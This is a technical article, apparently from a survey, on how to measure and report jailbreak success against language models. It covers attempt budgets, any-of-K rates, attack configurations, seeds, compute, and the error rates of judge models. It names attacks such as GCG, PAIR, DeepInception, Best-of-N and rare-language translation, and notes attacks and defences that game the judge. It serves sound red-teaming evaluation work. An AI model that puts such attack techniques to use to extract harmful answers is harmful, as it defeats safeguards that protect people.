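When a language model samples its answers, an attack's success rate can keep rising for as long as the evaluator keeps sampling, so the evaluator can't apply the rule for image attacks, which is to raise the effort until the result stops changing. For example, a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per response succeeds 63% of the time within 1,000 responses and almost always within 10,000. The number of responses an attacker can get depends on prices, rate limits and account bans, so a report should show the success rate over a range of attempt budgets K.

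### One response or any of K

One-shot success is the share of requests for which a single response succeeds. Any-of-K success is the share for which at least one of K responses succeeds. If responses are independent, the any-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over the requests, where p is again the chance that a single response to a request succeeds. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a very different number.

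Suppose two systems each have 10% one-shot success. On system A, every request succeeds with probability p = 0.1. On system B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. With K = 20 responses per request, the any-of-K rate, which counts a request as a success if at least one response succeeds, is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, on system A and still 10% on system B. These two systems are the extremes because (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p, so any variation in p between requests lowers the any-of-K rate. One-shot success of 10% is therefore consistent with any rate between 10% and 88% for 20 responses.

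Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of p to forecast success at budgets too large to test. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N,

any-of-N success ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

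where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero, so success grows slowly. The version that usually worked best starts from the rate measured with n responses:

any-of-N success ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n success) · (n/N)^α.

If 100 responses break 60% of the requests, the forecast for 1,000 responses is 84% with α = 0.4 and 75% with α = 0.2. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 responses based on 100 had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in the paper's introduction), against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The forecast always approaches 100% as N grows, because a Beta distribution leaves no requests with exactly zero probability of success. It can therefore be too high when some requests never succeed and the others succeed only occasionally, so it needs to be checked against a longer run on at least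 some of the requests.

Feng and colleagues also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with lower one-shot success had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. The way success grows with more attempts can differ too. When every request has the same p, the share of unbroken requests shrinks exponentially with K, but under the Beta model it shrinks only as a power of N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report both patterns, with slow polynomial growth in success under plain sampling and exponential growth once the attacker injects an adversarial prompt.

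### Comparisons that gave one side more attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation's score used the best of 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, while GCG's used a single response. GCG had generated as many as 500 candidate prompts per request, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any worked.

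To isolate the effect of the sampling settings, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses from each of the 49 settings for 100 requests. One-shot success stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while any-of-49 success rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the per-response success probability p for many requests, but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. When K is large, even a small increase matters, since raising p from 0 to 0.03 raises the chance of at least one success in 49 tries from 0 to 78%. The gain came from combining random sampling with many attempts, not from any setting that made a single response more dangerous.

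Chouldechova and colleagues then examined a large published study of 17 jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. That study allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts but gave its baseline, the unaltered request, only one. When they drew 50 responses to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, success reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in the study had scored 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two evaluations used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Temperature 2.0 is also twice the highest value in the original Generation Exploitation experiments.

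Repeated sampling also works at ordinary temperatures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8, their software's default. According to the strictest of their three judges, the success rate was 0% with one response per request and 50% with 100. An attack with a budget of K responses should therefore have to beat K responses to the unaltered request at the same temperature, a baseline both groups recommend.

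Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the number of responses allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Vicuna-7B, another open model, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of the 50 requests with up to 25 responses per request, while one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single response. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

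The revised protocol changed the number of searches as well as the response budget. Rewriting had run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and now it ran only one, so it lost four of its starting points. Nguyen and colleagues say their experiment can't separate how much of the reversal came from this loss and how much from the response limit. They ran each version once, and with 50 requests the sampling error on each rate is 5 to 7 points, far too small to explain a gap of 50 points. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret. If each response had had a 32% chance of success on every request, the attack would have succeeded on 85% of requests within five responses. The measured 66% suggests that the requests differed a good deal in difficulty.

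### Eleven attacks under shared call budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 attacks on five target models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests. The attacks ran under common limits of up to 100 calls to the target per request. Every answer the attack obtains counts as a call, including refusals, warm-up answers and each answer in a batch. The attack stops at its first success.

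On Llama-3.1-8B, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests at 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for the Best-of-N attack. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. With 200 requests, TAP's early lead is about 3.5 standard errors and its later deficit is a little under two, so the lead is better established than the reversal. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but the ranking at 100 calls still depends on the target model. Best-of-N was far ahead on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models (92.0% to 58.0% and 71.0% to 22.5%) and far behind on GPT-4o (54.5% to 85.0%).

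He et al. report the average number of target calls alongside the success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 16.2 for TAP and 27.4 for Best-of-N. These averages depend on the cap of 100 calls per request, since each failed request uses all 100. TAP failed on 8.5% of requests, which contributed 8.5 calls to its average of 16.2, while its successes took 8.4 calls on average. A report should give the calls used by failed and successful requests separately, or at least state the cap.

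Attacks with a fixed list of prompts fit awkwardly into this scheme. One with eight templates reached 95.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and then ran out of prompts, so its curve is flat from the eighth call. Because He and colleagues set the temperature of every target to 0, where repeating a prompt changes little, their comparison lacks the plain-resampling baseline. They do state the response length, which is 1,024 tokens (word pieces) for ordinary models and 3,072 for models that reason before answering. HarmBench reports that measured success falls as answers get longer, although Chouldechova and colleagues suspect errors by the judge there.

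The number of rounds an attacker gets matters just as much. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models that were working as agents, handling outside content on a user's behalf, in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when they scored only the attacker's first message, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds. The defending model kept no memory between rounds, so each round was an extra attempt informed by earlier answers, and the result could differ in a continuous conversation. Pooling three attacker models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though it also tripled the number of attempts.

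The same benchmark shows why success rates based on few attacks need confidence intervals. Each defender faced 15 attacks per scenario. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 36–80%) and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 (1–30%). The intervals do not overlap, but either rate could be off by more than 20 points.

### Success across configurations

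Most attacks have settings of their own, and papers tend to report the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured what this leaves out. They ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, which relies on a helper model, they combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds, which makes nine configurations. For bijection learning, which encodes the request, they tested 36. They propose two numbers to accompany the usual success rate:

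variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests that at least one configuration broke.

A sensitivity of 0 means all configurations did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best rate is far from typical.

| Attack and target | Configurations | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
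| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Both new numbers depend heavily on which configurations are in the grid. The PAIR grid includes runs of one and two rounds, which involve less attack effort. If only the three-round runs on Mistral-7B are counted, the best rate is 69%, the mean is 59%, and the sensitivity falls from 0.425 to 0.14. An author could also lower the sensitivity by leaving out configurations that do badly.

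Union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one configuration, can rise because the configurations differ or because each request gets more attempts. In three-round runs on Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates together broke 88% of the requests, against 69% for the best template, but they had three times as many rounds in total. Running the best template three times would show how much of the 19-point gain comes from using different templates. Maple and colleagues ran only one stream of PAIR in each configuration, so their results don't include this comparison. A union over 36 configurations likewise gives every request 36 attempts, so it should be reported alongside the share of requests that a single configuration breaks at least once in 36 attempts.

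The bijection attack has a parameter for the number of letters its encoding leaves unchanged, and on all three models the best configuration leaves all 26 unchanged. In effect, the attacker sent the request without any encoding. Excluding the six such configurations lowers the best rate on Mistral-7B from 81% to 28% and the mean from 15.9% to 6.0%. Readers can discover this only because Maple and colleagues published the whole grid, which supports their proposal better than either summary number does.

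They answer the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because an attacker can achieve it. They keep the best rate in their reporting package but note that it hides the requests that only other configurations would break. The best rate is also biased upward when authors pick the configuration after seeing the results. If 36 configurations all had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the highest-scoring one would reach about 60% on 100 requests by chance. Choosing the configuration on one set of requests and reporting its success on another removes the bias. Chouldechova and colleagues list these as separate quantities and point out that papers use the label "Top-1" both for the best single configuration and for success with at least one configuration.

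### How much repeated runs differ

Two runs of the same attack with the same settings can also give different results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with two judge models and five random seeds. They count a prompt as successful only if the result is judged harmful in all k evaluations, whereas any-of-K success requires only one. If the evaluations are independent and each has probability p of success, all k succeed with probability p^k. With p = 0.9 and ten evaluations, at least one success is practically certain, but the probability of ten successes is only 35%. Any-of-K is suitable when an attacker needs just one harmful answer, while all-of-k shows whether a prompt that worked once can be relied on.

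Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, without changing the order of the attacks. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, so it came from randomness in the judge's verdicts. Attackers can also require repeated successes when they select prompts. Accepting a prompt only after ten successes in a row, instead of one, raised its later all-of-10 success rate by 12 to 30 points.

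The rates varied between seeds by up to 20 percentage points in most cases and by 50 in one. Those figures are hard to interpret because the main text describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, while the appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds. At a 50% success rate with five seeds, the interval would be about ±1.4 points for 1,000 prompts (5,000 results) and ±13 points for ten prompts (50 results). If the set had ten prompts, a 20-point spread is a difference of two prompts.

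Monteuuis and colleagues want every paper to state how many successes in a row the attacker required before accepting a prompt, how many evaluations the final score required, and the judge's temperature. They treat the seed and the target's temperature as secondary because neither changed the ranking of attacks, and they advise averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters. Their advice on the target's temperature is too relaxed. Changing that temperature moved their success rates by up to 18 points, though in no consistent direction, which fits Chouldechova and colleagues' finding that one-shot success rates barely changed with temperature. But the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, so a report that allows more than one attempt (K above 1) has to state it.

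Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for repeats. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Calls, computation or both

Researchers disagree about what the horizontal axis should measure. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for total computation, by analogy with the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. They count floating-point operations and estimate one pass through a model as

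operations ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

with a backward pass costing about twice as much. This puts attacks that need gradients, helper models or only fixed templates on one scale. On an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, all three kinds reached 100% success within ten queries. Yet the template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations per request to break half of the requests, and the gradient-based attack needed 59.3 trillion, 6.4 times as many. A count of queries would show no difference in cost. The experiments used ten seeds throughout, with a confidence interval on every figure.

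*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also relates attack success to the attacker's computation, for four types of attack. It proposes a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and finds that prompt-based attacks are more efficient than optimisation-based ones.

He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the target model, for three reasons. Every attack without access to the model's internals has to query the target, whereas only some use helper models. Providers limit access through quotas and abuse detection, so calls are often the scarce resource. Anyone can count calls exactly, while outsiders can only guess at the computation inside a closed model. He and colleagues concede that a call count leaves out the length of the texts, the price and the human labour of writing templates by hand.

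Measuring attacks by computation has a similar limitation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counted total operations, acknowledges that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as requiring no computation. It argues that developers are likely to patch such prompts, which makes them short-lived.

The figures of Ehghaghi and colleagues have two further problems. The computation needed to break half of the requests with the gradient-based attack rose 20-fold from a model of 0.5 billion parameters to one of 7 billion, but most of that rise occurred because the larger model is about 15 times the size and each pass through it takes proportionally more computation. Also, an attacker who uses a hosted service doesn't do that computation.

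The other problem is the judge's compute. One pass of their 8-billion-parameter judge over about 2,000 tokens takes 32 trillion operations by the formula above, more than the 9.2 trillion they report for the whole template attack. Their totals therefore don't follow from the formula and the text lengths they give, although the ratio roughly does. For a single step of each attack, the formula gives a ratio of about 50 without the judge and about 7 with it, because judging makes up most of the compute in the attack that uses less. It makes sense to count the judge's compute only when the attacker needs its verdicts to continue.

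A third option, used by He and colleagues, is to record helper calls separately and plot them against target calls. The attack that needed the fewest target calls averaged 3.9 across five models but used many helper calls. No attack that relied on a helper model used the fewest of both kinds of call at every level of success. Nguyen and colleagues also want each resource reported separately, because a combined score hides what each one contributes.

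Reporting separate counts seems safest, because a reader can derive the other measures from them. For an open model, a reader can estimate computation from the calls, tokens and model sizes, but can't recover the number of calls from the total number of operations. Which count to put on the main axis depends on the claim. Target calls suit a hosted model whose provider can block an account. Computation is a better measure of effort for an open model, because an attacker can run as many queries as the hardware allows.

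### The curve and the table

The main figure should plot the share of requests for which the attack succeeds against the number of responses sampled from the target model. The axis for the number of responses should start at 1 and be logarithmic, so that results for small budgets are readable. The figure should have one line for each attack and one for plain resampling at the same temperature.

If the responses are independent, one run of n responses per request supplies the whole line. Suppose c of the n responses to a request succeeded. The chance that K of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

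1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 responses, K = 10 gives 19%. The average over requests is the any-of-K rate. For attacks that react to earlier answers the order matters, so the evaluator should instead record the call at which each request first broke.

The uncertainty band should come from several complete runs of the attack and from resampling whole requests, because responses to the same request are not independent. A small histogram of c/n across requests would also help, because it would distinguish system A, where every request succeeds a tenth of the time, from system B, where a tenth of the requests always succeed.

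The table beside the figure should have these entries for each attack:

| Entry | What to give |
|---|---|
| Success | One-shot rate, and any-of-K rates at several values of K, with intervals |
| Target responses | The limit, the average for successes, the number of failures, and what counts as one response |
| Helper models | Name, size, calls and tokens per request |
| Search | Number of separate searches, steps in each, and the rule for stopping |
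| Turns | The limit, and whether the target remembers earlier turns |
| Sampling | Temperature and maximum response length |
| Configurations | Every one tried, with the best, mean and combined rates and the responses behind each |
| Repeats | Number of complete runs, and the range of their results |
| Baseline | The unaltered request with the same K and temperature |

Authors should also publish the outcome of each response where they can do so safely. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate success at a different K.

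## Reporting the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

A language model's answer can be hard to score even when the request is obviously harmful, because there is no label to check it against. A model asked how to build a bomb might refuse, recite general chemistry, confidently give instructions that would never work, or give working instructions. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb instructions are useful.

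A judge approximates the evaluator's criterion for a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies seldom state this criterion. "Success" might mean that the response broke a company policy, that the model did not refuse, that the answer would help someone do harm, or that it led to a completed task. A judge can be accurate for one of these criteria and inaccurate for another, so its accuracy means little unless the criterion is specified.

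### Kinds of judge and their usual errors

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This method is free and perfectly repeatable, but it counts gibberish and changes of subject as successes, and an answer that apologises before helping as a failure. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge with the majority vote of three experts. The keyword judge flagged 53.2% of the harmless responses as harmful and missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. GPT-4, given written instructions, also missed 13.2% of the harmful responses but flagged only 4.8% of the harmless ones.

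A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on responses that people have labelled or ranked. HarmBench, for example, includes one built on Llama 2 13B. Classifiers tend to fail on text unlike their training data. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that flagged responses consisting only of the unknown-word or end-of-text marker.

Many recent evaluations give a general language model a rubric. StrongREJECT, a widely used one, asks whether the model refused (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and how specific (s) and convincing (c) the answer was, each from 1 to 5. The score is

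(1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8.

An answer rated 3 on both rubric scales scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a success if the threshold is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5". The verdict also depends on the model that applies the rubric. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested plain language-model judges on human-labelled responses, of which 21% were jailbreaks. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that were real jailbreaks with the share of real jailbreaks flagged, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 depending on the model. Flagging every response would have scored 0.35.

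Language-model judges can also give inconsistent verdicts at temperatures above 0, and even consistent verdicts can be wrong. This inconsistency is why the all-of-k success rates reported by Monteuuis and colleagues fell as k rose. The effect was largest for the Crescendo attack, whose all-of-10 rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

Human raters are the usual reference, but they also need instructions. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict of safe or unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether a response legitimised the harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled the harm. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining responses.

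### How the judge's errors enter the success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the criterion. The judge flags some share of these, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the rest, its false positive rate (FPR). True successes make up α of all responses and failures make up 1 − α, so

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Both systems have α = 0.5, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. Yet one system shows an attack success rate of 0.60 and the other 0.46. Those figures determine the judge's error rates:

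| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

False alarms by the judge raise the reported attack success rate and missed successes lower it, but accuracy counts both as errors. A judge that agrees with humans 80% of the time can therefore make the success rate too high or too low. On system X, the judge wrongly counts 15% of attempts as successes and misses successes in another 5%, so the reported rate is 10 points too high. On system Y, these figures are 8% and 12%, so the reported rate is 4 points too low.

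In practice, judges' error rates differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often labelled a safe style of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on answers from five target models and found that one judge's agreement with the human labels was especially low for DeepSeek and Qwen3. Errors can also depend on the attack. Adding a string of nonsense characters to a request may make the model ramble, and some judges misclassify rambling as compliance.

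The raw rate is too high whenever the true success rate α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.75 for system X. The overestimate is largest for strong defences. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected raw rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for α gives

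α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from medical screening, where it dates from 1978, and add a confidence interval. The correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system X and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system Y, so the false difference disappears.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires TPR to exceed FPR. When the gap between them is small, the correction greatly magnifies errors. An error of 3 points in the measured rate becomes 5 points in the corrected rate if the gap is 0.6, but 30 points if it is 0.1. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 suggests that the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

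Correcting one system's results with error rates measured on another can also mislead. Applying system X's rates to system Y gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.27, so two equally vulnerable systems appear 23 points apart, when the uncorrected gap was only 14. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge's TPR on biology exam questions exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model's answers but by only 0.09 for another's. Sharing error rates between models could even make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. Jailbreak responses probably vary in style at least as much as exam answers do, so the same risk should apply to them.

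Measuring the rates takes more human labels than one might expect. Lee and colleagues say about 200 are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1, but the corrected rate in their example is exactly zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. For system X, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses, their variance formula gives a margin of about ±9 points even if the judge scores an unlimited number of responses. Labelling 200 randomly chosen responses without using the judge would give ±7 points.

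According to one analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on successful and failed attacks must be right about 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts can beat using the same labels to count successes directly. A less accurate judge is still useful if one set of labels can serve many evaluations, but only if its error rates stay the same across them, which the evaluator has to check with new labels.

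### False positives grow with the number of attempts

The formula applies to single responses. When any of K responses can count as a success, the judge has K chances to make a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm follows the any-of-K formula, with f in place of p:

1 − (1 − f)^K.

With f = 0.02 and K = 50 this is 64%, so an attack that never produced a harmful answer would appear to work on nearly two thirds of the requests. To keep the figure below 5% at K = 50, f has to be about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes roughly 3,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. None of the human-labelled sets for jailbreak judges described here is large enough to confirm this for each attack separately.

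Assuming that the judge's errors are independent across responses is pessimistic. If the judge always misclassifies the answers to 2% of the requests and never misclassifies the others, apparent success stays at 2% however many responses the attacker draws. Real errors presumably fall in between, so Nguyen and colleagues advise checking the judge both on single responses and on the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response out of many.

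A person could also read the flagged response for every request that counts as broken, which means at most 100 responses for 100 requests. This catches false alarms but not harmful responses the judge missed. A false alarm doesn't show that the attack failed on that request, because another of its K responses may be harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

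### Three judges on the same eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model. They scored the results with refusal keywords, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
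|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a helper model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (gradient search for a suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

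The translation attack ranks first under the keyword judge and last under the rubric. It translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani, then translates the answer back into English. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request. For instance, a request for a defamatory letter produced a description of such a letter. The keyword judge counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, while the rubric scores them low because they don't help with the request.

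The rubric judge is sometimes more lenient than the classifier or the keyword judge. DeepInception scores 37.3% under the rubric and zero under the classifier. On Vicuna, persuasion scores 100% under the rubric and 92% under keywords, so for some requests the rubric judge counted a success even though every response contained a refusal phrase.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The judges may apply different criteria, and each could be right by its own, or they may share a criterion and make different mistakes. Only independent labels for individual responses can show which is the case. For the translation attack, reading the responses largely answers the question, at least if the criterion is useful help. For DeepInception there is no such check, and Nguyen and colleagues never validated the Qwen3 judge. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked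 first when Qwen3 was the judge. That might be a coincidence, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favour their own output.

The comparison also doesn't separate the choice of judge from how multiple responses to an attack were handled. The keyword rule counted a success if any response passed, the rubric judge took the highest score, and the classifier saw only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model.

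The judges also gave different success rates for the experiment in which Llama 2 7B answered each unaltered request 100 times. The 50% success rate came from the rubric, while the classifier gave 80% and keywords 100%. With a single response per request, keywords had given 0%. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. If only 5% of the responses to a request lacked a refusal phrase, 100 responses would include at least one such response 99% of the time, so a keyword rate of 100% is nearly inevitable with this many responses. One author read through the results and informally estimated the true rate at about 42%, without written criteria. This is close to the rubric's 50%, which is some evidence that the model does give harmful answers when asked often enough.

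### How judges compare with human labels

Recent studies that check judges against human labels reach very different conclusions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two human-labelled sets. The best, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It was right on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that asked a model for a single overall verdict did worse. Since Mu ran all the prompted judges on the same model, the differences among them come from their procedures.

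A judge's false positives and false negatives can partly cancel in the success rate it reports. One of the weaker judges, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was right on 85.5% of 330 responses, 73 of which were harmful. Its published scores imply that it missed 18 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones. It would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true rate of 22%, although 48 of its verdicts are wrong. With other targets or attacks, the two kinds of error might not cancel.

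*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges do little better than chance. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, then tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time. Moving the threshold didn't help. The judge JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 50%.

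Much of the contrast with Mu's results probably comes from how the study chose its responses. People labelled only those that an automatic StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. If an attack produces 10,000 responses, 200 of them harmful, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.04 is right 96% of the time but flags 190 harmful responses and 392 harmless ones. A study of only those 582 includes every harmless response that the judge wrongly flagged and none of the easy refusals. Other judges are likely to misclassify many of the same harmless responses.

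The near-chance accuracy therefore describes how these judges do on the responses that count as successes, which matter most for a reported success rate. It does not estimate how they do on all responses, so it should not be used in the correction formula. Attacks that draw many samples collect many responses that count as successes. In one comparison in the study, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after it. The correction multiplied the rate by the share of flagged responses that were harmful. For single responses, this gives TPR · α, which is somewhat too low whenever the judge misses real successes.

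The same study found that human-rated harm did not rise consistently as the attacks optimised further, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from exploiting the judge. One of the attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's scores to guide its search, so it can adapt to that judge. Rando and colleagues describe a similar problem with defences. A defence that filters its outputs with the evaluator's own judge will look perfectly safe, because it has already removed every output that the judge would flag.

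### What to report about the judge

A report should give the following:

- The criterion in writing, ideally with one response that just meets it and one that just misses. It should say whether partial or inaccurate help counts. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted both, so instructions for a bomb that would not explode were still a success.
- The judge's exact version, its full prompt, its temperature and what happens to verdicts the software can't read. StrongREJECT's published accuracy doesn't transfer to a different model reading the same rubric.
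- The threshold, and the success rate at one or two others.
- TPR and FPR for each target and each attack, with the number of human labels behind each. The labelled sample must include responses that the judge passed as harmless, or nobody can estimate how many successes it missed.
- Whether the attack or the defence used the same judge, or one closely related to it, during its search or training.
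- Results under a second judge, on the same saved responses.

Estimating a separate judge error rate for every pair of target and attack is usually impractical. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has 859 labelled responses from ten attacks on 12 systems, about seven per pair, and none from two attacks that its makers added later. Reporting error rates per target and per attack is more realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix with error rates by target model and by subject area. These rates matter because the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area. A judge that missed a fifth of real successes and had no false alarms would measure a true success rate of 90% as 72%, and the jailbreak would not count as universal.

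The second judge should be of a different kind, and the report should count disagreements in each direction, not just the totals. Two judges can both report 40% and still disagree on 30 of 100 requests, if each flags 15 that the other does not. A person should read those 30 first, then a sample of the cases where the judges agree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong on several kinds of request.

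## What a complete ablation table contains

A complete ablation table contains the claim, the main result with its uncertainty, and how much that result changes when the evaluator varies each choice behind it. An evaluator can copy the template below and fill in one of the two right-hand columns. For a missing entry, "not run" with a reason is more useful than a blank.

| Entry | Image classifier | Language model |
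|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Norm, headline radius, any wrong label or a chosen one, what the attacker knows | What counts as success, what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows |
| Inputs | Dataset, number of images, how the evaluator drew them | Source and number of requests, and how many would be harmful to answer |
| Performance without an attack | Clean accuracy on the same images | Scores on ordinary tasks, refusals of harmless requests, success of the unaltered request |
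| Main result | Per-input worst case at the headline radius, with an interval | Any-of-K success at the headline K, with an interval |
| Range | Accuracy from radius zero until it reaches zero | Success from K = 1 to the limit |
| Effort | Iterations, step size, restarts, and the result with twice the iterations | Responses, helper calls, search steps, turns, temperature, response length |
| Proxies | Each loss, approximate gradient and substitute model | The judge with its error rates, a second judge, and any model that guides the search |
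| Defence parts removed | Each part alone, then all of them | System prompt, safety training, input filter and output filter, where the evaluator can switch them off |
| Seeds | Training runs and attack runs, listed separately | Complete runs of the attack |
| Comparison | Rival defences under the strongest known attack | Rival attacks or defences at the same K |
| Cost | Passes per image, GPU-hours, and the total with discarded runs | Calls and tokens for the target, the helpers and the judge |
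| Records | Outcome for each image, code, model weights | Outcome for each response, code, model version and date |

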